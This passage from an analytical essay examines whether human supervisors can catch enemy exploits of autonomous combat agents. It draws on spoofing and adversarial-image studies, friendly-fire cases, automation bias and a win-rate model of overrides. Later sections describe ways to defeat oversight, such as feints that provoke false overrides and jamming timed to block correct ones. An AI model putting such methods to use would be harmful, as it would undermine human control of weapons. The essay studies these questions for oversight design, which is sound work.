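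Performance was uneven, though. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, reported that people's success rate in detecting attacks was above 80 percent in 65 percent of sessions. Seventeen percent of participants lost at least one drone because of incorrect detections.

These are respectable results for a hedge, but the operators had advantages that a supervisor in combat might not have. In Elfar and colleagues' experiment, the simulator signalled when to check, the operators knew what kind of problem to look for, and the attacker never tampered with the video.

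False alarms would be a bigger problem if attacks were rare. Suppose that operators get 17 percent of checks wrong whether or not a drone is under attack, and that an enemy has misdirected one drone in 20. In 1,000 checks, operators would catch about 42 of the 50 misdirected drones but raise about 160 false alarms, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. That rate would be tolerable if an alarm led only to a second check, but not if it led the operator to abandon the mission.

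Elfar and colleagues then tried to make each check more informative. They asked people to rate how similar pairs of places looked, and used the answers to predict where an operator would be able to tell the drone's true position from the reported one. Planning software could then choose the route and when to check. The researchers assumed an attacker would push the drone off course gradually, because automatic defences can detect sudden jumps. The longer the drone flew without a check, the lower the accuracy the software could guarantee. In the example mission, the drone needed more than four checks to be guaranteed any chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack.

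The researchers also asked people which of two places was less likely to be mistaken for the drone's target. One was where an attacker could divert a drone on the shortest route, and the other was where an attacker could divert a drone on the route the software considered safest. People with enough time tended to choose the second, as the software predicted. People under a tight time limit showed no clear preference and said they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to inspect the lower one. A second view may therefore be valuable on a long flight to the target but of little use in a dogfight.

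### Pilots who blame their instruments

People who do not expect an attack may notice its effects without recognising the cause. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots each flew three simulated flights in a light aircraft. False navigation data led towards the wrong airport on one flight and, in bad weather, towards the wrong one of two parallel runways on another. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off. No alarm sounded and there was no air traffic controller to help, but on each flight the pilots still had some accurate information, such as the moving map or the engine gauges.

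The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds and the most experienced group 42.0. All the pilots seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They spent about 71 percent of their viewing time on the main flight display and related navigation readings, where the false data appeared. Pilots who concentrated on these tended to take slightly longer to detect the problem.

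This is much longer than the six seconds for noticing in the earlier invented example. A trained supervisor should do better than a student who also has to fly the aircraft, and real aircraft have alarms that may catch some attacks. But the simulator could not falsify the map, which Durieux and colleagues think limited the number of errors. An enemy who could falsify every display would presumably cause more.

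A wrong diagnosis could be harmless, because a pilot who thinks an instrument has failed will stop relying on it, which is also a good response to false data. It became harmful when pilots ignored the backup instruments that were still correct and started the wrong procedure. The researchers' most serious category included pilots who dived steeply to regain speed, which is dangerous if the aircraft never lost any. More experienced pilots had fewer bad outcomes, although they also rarely suspected spoofing.

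The diagnosis matters more when a supervisor oversees a fleet, because a broken instrument affects one aircraft while an attack may affect all of them. A supervisor who mistakes an attack for a broken instrument has no reason to warn the other aircraft.

### How people see altered images

If an agent chooses targets by camera, an enemy may alter the scene or the image itself so that the agent's software misreads it. Researchers call the result an adversarial image. A supervisor who looks at the same image may recognise what it really shows, and experiments suggest that this depends partly on how long they look.

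In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of meaningless patterns. The participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the researchers had altered the picture to push image-recognition programs towards the wrong answer. They made fewer when the same alteration was upside down, so lower picture quality alone did not explain the extra mistakes. With unlimited time, people generally saw the picture correctly.

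An operator who glances hurriedly is therefore more likely to share the machine's mistake than one who looks carefully. But 63 milliseconds is far shorter than any practical inspection, and the researchers used a model of blurring in the human eye to design the alterations. The experiment shows that people can share a machine's mistake, but it doesn't show that they usually would.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker effect without a time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. With the smallest alterations, which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, their choices followed the alteration 52 percent of the time in one experiment, compared with 50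 percent expected by chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations followed them 85.3 percent of the time.

When people only had to identify what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors. An operator with time to look will therefore nearly always recognise a truck. But the operator can spot the agent's mistake only if they also know how the agent classified the truck, so the display should show the agent's label next to the picture.

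Without the label, the operator would have to guess how the machine had gone wrong. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested such guesses in eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants learned that a machine had labelled pictures in surprising ways and had to work out which labels it had given. In the first experiment, they chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, and picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time. People also did better than chance with pictures that looked like television static, and improved with practice.

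This is weaker support for human oversight than it may appear, because the participants knew that the machine had given a surprising answer and had a list of possible answers. A supervisor's main problem is noticing that anything is wrong. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* also disputes the result, reporting that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. Commanders should therefore not count on supervisors to predict how an agent will misread a picture.

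How often people notice the alteration itself depends heavily on how the picture was altered. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with the originals. They identified pictures with one kind of altered patch 94.5 percent of the time, but pictures with a patch designed to be inconspicuous only 4.2 percent of the time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) mixed altered and untouched pictures and told people to look for alterations, and these people flagged 42 percent of the altered pictures, or 27.4 percent when the alterations were smaller.

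By contrast, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, used 346 participants to test six methods that make less restricted changes, for instance to an object's colour. None produced imperceptible changes. But an enemy can choose among methods, so the average across them is a poor guide to what a supervisor would face.

Zhou and Firestone argue that tiny alterations are fragile and often stop working when someone rotates or resizes the picture. If so, an enemy who has to paint a pattern on a vehicle will probably need one that people can see. An enemy who has broken into the data link can avoid this problem by altering the image directly. Even then, a supervisor who sees a truck in the image can catch the system's misidentification of it without noticing the alteration.

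### When an independent view helps

The best reply to the objection that an exploit may be too subtle to notice is that people and machines make different mistakes. A supervisor does not need to understand the enemy's trick if they can look at the scene themselves and see that the agent has misread it.

This argument depends on how often the supervisor is wrong when the agent is wrong. Suppose a supervisor misjudges 10 percent of all scenes. If their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, they will correctly judge 90 percent of the scenes the agent gets wrong, but they will judge none of those scenes correctly if every deception that fools the agent also fools them. The supervisor's overall accuracy could be the same in both cases.

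Evidence is mixed on how much people and models make the same mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which image-recognition models that resist attacks still made different errors from people. But *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that recent models match or exceed human accuracy and respond more like people. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes for a supervisor to catch, but the supervisor may share more of those that remain.

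An independent view is most promising against behavioural exploits, such as the Marines' cardboard box. An attentive guard could recognise that trick by understanding the scene more broadly, even without a better sensor.

A supervisor usually needs a separate source, such as the Duke operators' video, to recognise false data. Knowing what normal readings look like can also help. On one of Durieux and colleagues' flights, the displayed speed rose although the engine was not producing more power. A pilot who knew how those readings normally relate could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about GPS attacks.

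The argument fails when all the information comes through one corrupted feed. The supervisor can then only watch for odd behaviour by the agent, such as the aimless troop movements in the command-and-control attacks, and a subtler attack might not produce such an obvious sign.

Software could compare the video with the map instead of a person, and it would not get tired or have to choose which drone to watch. Much of the protection in the Duke experiments may therefore come from the second view and not from the human. A person adds most when the enemy could also fool the comparison software. This matters because image-recognition software is a frequent target of such attacks, but it is a narrower advantage than a general ability to see what machines miss.

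### Telling a brilliant move from a blunder

Even a supervisor with a clear and independent view may not recognise a good decision when the agent is better at the task. In March 2016, the AI program AlphaGo played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally avoided such a move because it lets the opponent take a lot of secure territory along the side. Professional commentators at first thought it might be a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. The stone later proved valuable, and AlphaGo won the game.

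David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, said the program's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. A supervisor told to stop any move that no professional would play would have blocked one of the most admired moves in the history of Go.

Two games later, AlphaGo made a real mistake in answering Lee's unexpected move 78, a wedge in the centre. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the mistake came on move 79, when AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87. As in KataGo's games, the program's confidence gave no timely warning. A supervisor who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would also have had a reason not to intervene.

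A supervisor could try to tell a good but strange move from a mistake by asking what the move could gain. Professionals who studied AlphaGo's move 37 could see that it gave influence over the centre of the board. KataGo's gift of two stones had no such purpose. But finding a move's purpose can take minutes, and a supervisor may miss one that exists. In a dogfight, the aircraft would have moved on long before the supervisor finished.

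Supervisors could instead compare the agent's manoeuvres with its own record, since a manoeuvre that no human pilot would fly may be routine for the agent. One that it has never flown in thousands of simulated fights deserves suspicion. Software could make this comparison faster than a person. But it would not help in the imagined dive, because the agent normally dives after an opponent that seems to be losing speed.

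## How have people performed when supervising automated weapons?

Armed forces have relied on people to supervise automated weapons for decades, often with lives at stake. Some crews have shot down their own side's aircraft, and a Soviet officer may have prevented a nuclear war. But nearly all the recorded cases involve malfunctions and bad data rather than an enemy exploiting an agent.

### Patriot in 2003

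During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called this a substantial success. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These were two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

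Operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and had little to check them against. Patriot used coded signals to request identification from aircraft, but the Defense Science Board found that this system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but could hardly have discovered the mistake from the icon alone.

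After that shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

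Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the case as an example of a person ratifying a machine's decision. It seems better described as confusion, since the director did not think he was approving a shot. The standby setting had put him in the loop, and he did not notice that his own order moved him on the loop, where the system could fire without his approval.

He could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's finding hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board's account supports Hawley on the training, describing a largely automatic way of operating in which operators were taught to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 41,000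 flights by friendly aircraft and only nine missiles.

For a supervisor deciding whether to believe an alarm, the 18 percent matters more than the very low error rate of two mistakes in 41,000 flights. The Board concluded that operators needed more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### A warning that produced no order

On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two US Navy jets within about a minute. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that one missile hit and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.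 The crew also treated a third jet as a possible threat but did not fire at it.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how a legal officer with the carrier strike group noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the strike group's battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

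An immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet, and perhaps for the second missile. But the delay would have mattered a great deal if the ship had kept firing. At least one person correctly read a visible sign of the error, but no decision followed.

The Red Sea shootdown is weaker evidence about automation than the Patriot case. RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain* reports that investigators found poor tracking, identification failures and misaligned data networks, and also blamed fatigue. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. People made that decision, so the automation contributed mainly by giving them poor information.

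### Twenty seconds per target

Supervisors can also perform badly when they aren't facing an incoming missile. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza as bombing targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". Another said "the targets never end" and that 36,000 more were waiting.

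Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that Lavender reportedly made errors up to 10 percent of the time. According to +972, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man. This check would catch very few of the errors, because a male civilian mistaken for a fighter would pass. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine targets independently, so the account depends on the anonymous officers who gave it.

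If this is right, a reviewer who handled 50 targets a day spent about 17 minutes on all of them, and at a 10 percent error rate, five of the targets would have been wrong. He would have been right 45 times by approving everything, which gave him little reason to slow down.

The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require would have changed nothing here, because twenty seconds already exceeds it. The group also wants a command culture in which operators are expected to scrutinise the machine's recommendations.

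### Two errors that people caught

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is the most famous success of human oversight. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Scharre (2018) explains in *Army of None* that the country was already on alert for retaliation because the Soviet military had shot down an airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier.

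Petrov had minutes to decide whether the warning was real. Five missiles seemed to him too few for a first strike, and ground-based radars did not confirm the launches. He judged the warning false and did not report an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov's reasoning worked because nobody was trying to deceive him. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small launches as false alarms could have begun an attack with one.

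The second case dates from the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other.

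Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

Keating points out that nobody has explained in detail how the error came to light. The officials may have looked again as part of a routine check, or they may have been lucky. The story comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying.

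The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error, but passed it on in a more convincing form. The people who later caught it went back to the material behind the report, much as Petrov had another sensor to consult. They also had time, because an interception at sea takes much longer than a missile launch.

### Malfunctions compared with exploits

| Case | What the person saw | Time available | What the person did | Source of the error |
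|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | Icon for an anti-radar missile | About a minute | Fired | Misclassification |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Ballistic missile track | Not reported | Ordered launchers to ready, which caused a launch | Radar interference |
| USS *Gettysburg* | Jets labelled as threats | About a minute for both shots | Fired twice | Degraded systems and fatigue |
| Lavender | Recommended target | 20 seconds, reportedly | Approved | Misidentification |
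| Petrov | Five missile launches | Minutes | Judged the warning false | Reflected sunlight |
| Chinese ship | Standard intelligence report | Long enough to check sources | Called off the boarding | Chatbot's mistake |

As far as anyone has reported, no enemy deliberately caused any of these errors. The F/A-18 case comes closest to an exploit, because an enemy could create a false track on purpose by interfering with the radar. The supervisor would have the same few clues, and the enemy could choose a moment when a friendly aircraft was in the way.

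All six cases also had the same right response, which was to hold fire. The record has almost no evidence on how well people get an agent out of a trap.

Exploits could be easier or harder for supervisors to catch than malfunctions. An enemy who repeats a trick gives supervisors more practice at spotting it than they would get with a rare malfunction, but the enemy can also change the trick once supervisors have learned to recognise it.

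No one can calculate a success rate from these cases either. Investigators examine shootdowns and journalists report near-disasters, but hardly anyone records the times an operator correctly rejected an alarm.

### Automation bias, lost vigilance and lost skill

Lavender's reviewers apparently showed automation bias when they followed the machine's bad advice. The same bias can also make a supervisor overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm, which is more worrying when human oversight is meant to guard against the machine's blind spots.

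In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After giving an answer, they could change it in response to a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group.

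People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability and whether it was described as highly competent.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave a supervisor more trusting than no introduction. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign how much participants knew about AI, so people who had sought out a little experience of it may already have been more trusting. The participants were also members of the public, with no aircraft or crew at risk.

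*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that display design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show how an organisation's policies influence the bias, and Patriot's history is consistent with this. During the 1991 Gulf War, operators using automatic mode had several close calls with friendly aircraft, but none ended badly. By Hawley's account, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war and grew complacent. In 1992 he warned against relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

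A supervisor who distrusts the machine can still miss the crucial moment because of boredom. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. Patriot crews wait much longer for a real missile. About 60 batteries were deployed for 30 days with nine missiles to engage, an average of one missile per battery every 200 days. In an email to Hawley's organisation, the Army general Michael Vane described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to make people vigilant at the right time.

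Supervisors can also lose skills gradually. GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Targeting staffs may have the same problem. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because of outdated data in an AI-supported targeting system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI targeting project, saw no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people for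 such jobs in 2017.

In both examples, skills faded largely because of what the armed forces chose to practise. Patriot crews prepared for missiles, and the rest of the military was busy with counterterrorism. Such a loss is easier to repair than one that automation makes inevitable. However, skill loss will be hard to avoid when a machine takes over the task itself, because a pilot who supervises a dogfighting agent all year is not practising dogfights.

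### What overloaded supervisors do

Boredom is a problem when a machine rarely needs attention. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay that appears to date from 2024, US Army War College professors Hill and Gerras expect the opposite problem in a major war, with AI producing decisions faster than people can handle them.

The title refers to a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend fall behind while wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt and start hiding them in their clothes and mouths. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and has the belt sped up. Overloaded operators may similarly hide how little they are checking, so that their commanders conclude that oversight is working and demand more of them.

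Hill and Gerras argue that operators under this pressure could ask for help, give up or improvise. Help will be scarce because everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, so they will improvise. Some will bundle decisions, for example approving a whole package of strikes without examining each one. These operators would formally remain in the loop, but the machine would be making the individual choices. Others will defer to the machine's recommendations without following the procedures for checking them, which the essay illustrates with Lavender's 20-second reviews.

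Operators might also change the system's settings without permission. They could mark decisions as less urgent, give themselves longer to respond, have the system show less detail, or let it handle more cases alone. Each change would relieve the operator for the moment, but in a system whose parts depend closely on one another, it could also delay an urgent action elsewhere or hide a fact that should have stopped a strike.

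The Patriot standby arrangement supports that last concern, although commanders ordered it because they wanted more human control. A sensible change to one setting altered the effect of a familiar order, and a person under pressure forgot that the order now worked differently.

Much of the rest is prediction. The evidence for deference is a few anonymous accounts of Lavender, and the essay gives no military case of operators bundling decisions or secretly altering settings. Hill and Gerras also treat the pace as something people cannot control. That is true when a missile is incoming, but commanders with a list of 36,000 possible targets could have assigned more reviewers or approved fewer strikes.

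Still, their argument matters for human oversight as a hedge, because an enemy could overload supervisors deliberately. Sending many cheap decoys at once would push supervisors to approve actions in bundles, and one of those bundles could include a response to the exploit.

### Training and displays that helped

Experiments show that training can partly correct these weaknesses. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the computer making mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, although they still did not check everything. This suggests that supervisors of combat agents would benefit more from watching the agent lose to real exploits in simulation than from being warned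 that exploits exist.

Displaying a system's confidence can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (*Human Factors*, 2006) tested 30 flight instructors in a simulator with a system that advised them on how to handle ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continually updated estimate of the system's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. But such a display helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and KataGo was not.

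It is less clear how much such changes have helped in the field. The Army said in 2004 that lessons from Iraq had already improved Patriot's performance, through changes to hardware, software and procedures. But Hawley, who led the Army's effort to improve vigilance among Patriot operators, wrote in 2017 that he had become less optimistic about using such systems safely, and that the human problems were often harder to solve than the technical ones. After the Minab strike, according to Keating, Palantir changed its targeting software to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This automates the kind of check that exposed the false report about the Chinese ship, though the software could repeat a mistake that a person would notice.

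Americans for Responsible Innovation calls human oversight essential because people can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot, but it also doubts that operators can consistently identify failures in real time. Both positions can be true, depending on how much time operators have and whether they have an independent source of information.

### An argument from combat experience

Ray Ramos defends human judgment after making a serious mistake of his own. In August 2009 he was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts placed the enemy nearby, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

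Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide. He argues that a soldier on a city street has to work out whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. That takes an understanding of intentions and context, whereas software compares images with statistical patterns. He rejects the view of technologists such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that more data and computing power will overcome this limitation.

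Ramos's experience is good evidence of how confusing close combat is, but it does not show that a person would decide better than a machine. It also shows that several sources can agree and still mislead, as his three did.

Ramos limits his argument to ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer civilians and less clutter. Dogfighting agents operate in such an environment, so his defence of human judgment does not settle whether a person should supervise them.

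## When does an override do more harm than good?

A supervisor who stops an exploit may save a fight that the agent would have lost. But one who mistakes good flying for an exploit may lose a fight that the agent would have won. Whether supervision pays depends on how often each of these happens and how much it matters when it does. A simple model needs six quantities:

- *q* is the share of fights in which an enemy exploits the agent.
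- *h* is the chance that the supervisor catches an exploit and overrides the agent in time.
- *f* is the chance of a false override in an ordinary fight.
- *Wa* is the agent's win rate in ordinary fights.
- *We* is the agent's win rate when an enemy exploits it.
- *Wh* is the win rate after a human takes over.

Supervision raises the overall win rate if

*q* · *h* · (*Wh* − *We*) > (1 − *q*) · *f* · (*Wa* − *Wh*)

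The left side is the gain from catching exploits, and the right side is the loss from false overrides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent wins 90 percent of ordinary fights and 10 percent of exploited ones, and that a human who takes over wins half the time. The supervisor catches 60 percent of exploits and wrongly overrides the agent in 5 percent of ordinary fights. Overrides then do as much harm as good when *q*, the share of fights that are exploited, is about 7.7 percent, or one fight in 13.

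If the enemy exploits the agent in 2 percent of 1,000 fights, the supervisor catches 12 of the 20 exploits, which adds about 5 wins. But the supervisor also makes 49 false overrides in the other 980 fights, which subtract about 20 wins, so the win rate falls by about 1.5 percentage points. If the enemy exploits the agent in 30 percent of the fights, the supervisor catches 180 exploits and makes only 35 false overrides, and the win rate rises by about 5.8 points.

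The table adds a supervisor who makes false overrides four times as often.

| Share of fights with an exploit | Agent alone | With supervisor, *f* = 0.05 | With supervisor, *f* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| 2% | 88.4% | 86.9% | 81.0% |
| 7.7% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 78.3% |
| 25% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 67.6% |

### Why oversight looks wasteful at first

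In exercises and early in a war, before an enemy has found a blind spot, a supervisor can only lower the win rate. Once the enemy finds one it can exploit, it will do so repeatedly, and the supervisor becomes valuable.

Suppose the enemy finds an exploit after 900 fights and then uses it in 90 percent of the next 100. The supervisor reduces wins by 18 in the first period and increases them by about 21 in the second. A commander who judged by the first 900 fights would remove the supervisor just before they were needed.

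But the net gain is only about three wins in 1,000 fights. Once opponents start using the exploit, the supervisor needs about 84 fights to make up for the earlier losses. If the force noticed the pattern and withdrew the agent after 20 defeats, it would have done better without a supervisor. The case for supervision during fights is therefore strongest when a force would be slow to notice an exploit or could not do without the agent.

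### What moves the break-even point

The condition can also be written in terms of odds:

*q* / (1 − *q*) > (*f* / *h*) · (*Wa* − *Wh*) / (*Wh* − *We*)

In the example, the human's win rate is halfway between the agent's two win rates, so the last fraction equals one and only the ratio of false overrides to catches matters. But people may do much worse against an opponent that only a superhuman agent could beat. If the human won 30 percent of fights instead of 50, the break-even point would rise from 7.7 to 20 percent. If the human won no more often than the exploited agent, even catching every exploit would not help.

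Using a single *Wh* also favors the supervisor, because someone who takes over during an exploit inherits the agent's bad position, while someone who takes over by mistake usually inherits a good one. If people won 50 percent of fights after a false override but only 30 percent after a correct one, the break-even point would be about 14 percent.

The false override rate of 5 percent may be optimistic too. The drone operators at Duke University got about 17 percent of their checks wrong, and false overrides at that rate would put the break-even point at 22 percent. But a wrong answer to a check may not lead to an override, so the Duke figure is only a rough guide.

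### What win rates leave out

In the model, supervision does no harm unless the supervisor intervenes. This is roughly true with a human on the loop, but an agent with a human in the loop has to wait for approval in every fight. If waiting lowered the win rate by 2 points across all fights, the break-even point would double to about 15 percent.

Win rates also leave out civilian harm and escalation. If an agent destroys its target and kills a family next to it, that counts as a win, and stopping it would count as a false override. The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 may have prevented a war, but that would not show up in a win rate. Where holding fire is safe, even many false overrides may be acceptable to prevent one such mistake.

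Some losses are also too large to judge by averages. A force can lose a few extra aircraft in 1,000 fights and carry on, but a country cannot make up for a mistaken nuclear strike by doing better next time. This risk does not always justify an override, since wrongly stopping a defence against a nuclear missile could be just as disastrous.

American policy accepts a trade-off. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It tells developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. An unintended engagement is force used against the wrong people or objects. An enemy may be able to lure an agent into a losing dogfight without causing any unintended engagement, so a weapon could meet this goal and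 still be easy to exploit.

### Provoking false overrides

An enemy who knows a person is watching can try to make that person intervene. In the imagined dive, a second fighter might appear in the distance to make the supervisor call off an attack that would have succeeded. If such feints raised the rate of false overrides from 5 to 20 percent, the break-even point would rise from 7.7 to 25 percent.

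Feints are most useful to an enemy who has not found a real exploit. With the same invented numbers, a feint that provokes an override cuts the win rate from 90 to 50 percent. The feint would have achieved nothing without a supervisor, so the supervisor has given the enemy a way to beat an agent that had no known weakness. An enemy who does have an exploit should use it, because the win rate in those fights is only 34 percent even with a supervisor.

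Supervisors would learn from being fooled, but they might become too reluctant to override. If their false override rate fell back to 5 percent but they caught only 30 percent of exploits instead of 60, the break-even point would be about 14 percent, and the enemy would still benefit from its feints after they had stopped working.

A better response is to make false overrides less harmful. Instead of taking the controls, a supervisor might order the agent to break off and come around again. If a false override lowered the win rate by 10 points instead of 40, the break-even point would be back at 7.7 percent even with four times as many false overrides. The agent would have to be able to break off safely with an enemy nearby, which an exploit may prevent.

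### Jamming at the right moment

An enemy can also block the override by jamming the radio signals between the supervisor and the aircraft. The supervisor may then lose the video as well as the controls.

If the enemy jammed 80 percent of all fights at random and the agent carried on alone, correct and false overrides would both become rarer. Supervision would matter less, but the break-even point would stay the same. If the enemy instead jammed 80 percent of exploited fights and no others, it would block mainly correct overrides. The supervisor would then catch only 12 percent of exploits, and the break-even point would rise to about 29 percent.

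A supervisor aboard the aircraft avoids this problem, but American policy has moved away from requiring people to be close by. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the earlier directive expected people to be stationed with a supervised defensive weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version permits such weapons to operate over a network without anyone nearby. This protects the operators but makes the override depend on a link that an enemy can attack.

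### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine provides the best evidence of what armed forces do when they cannot rely on the link. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link a "tether" and the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most of them crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so both have a strong reason to make them work without the link.

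In the usual solution, a person chooses the target. The pilot flies the drone towards it and locks the software onto its image, so the drone can finish the attack alone if the link fails. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the guidance software, he said, "we simply could not hit it." Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems by then and installed some of them in thousands of drones. It maintained that a human must make any decision to strike.

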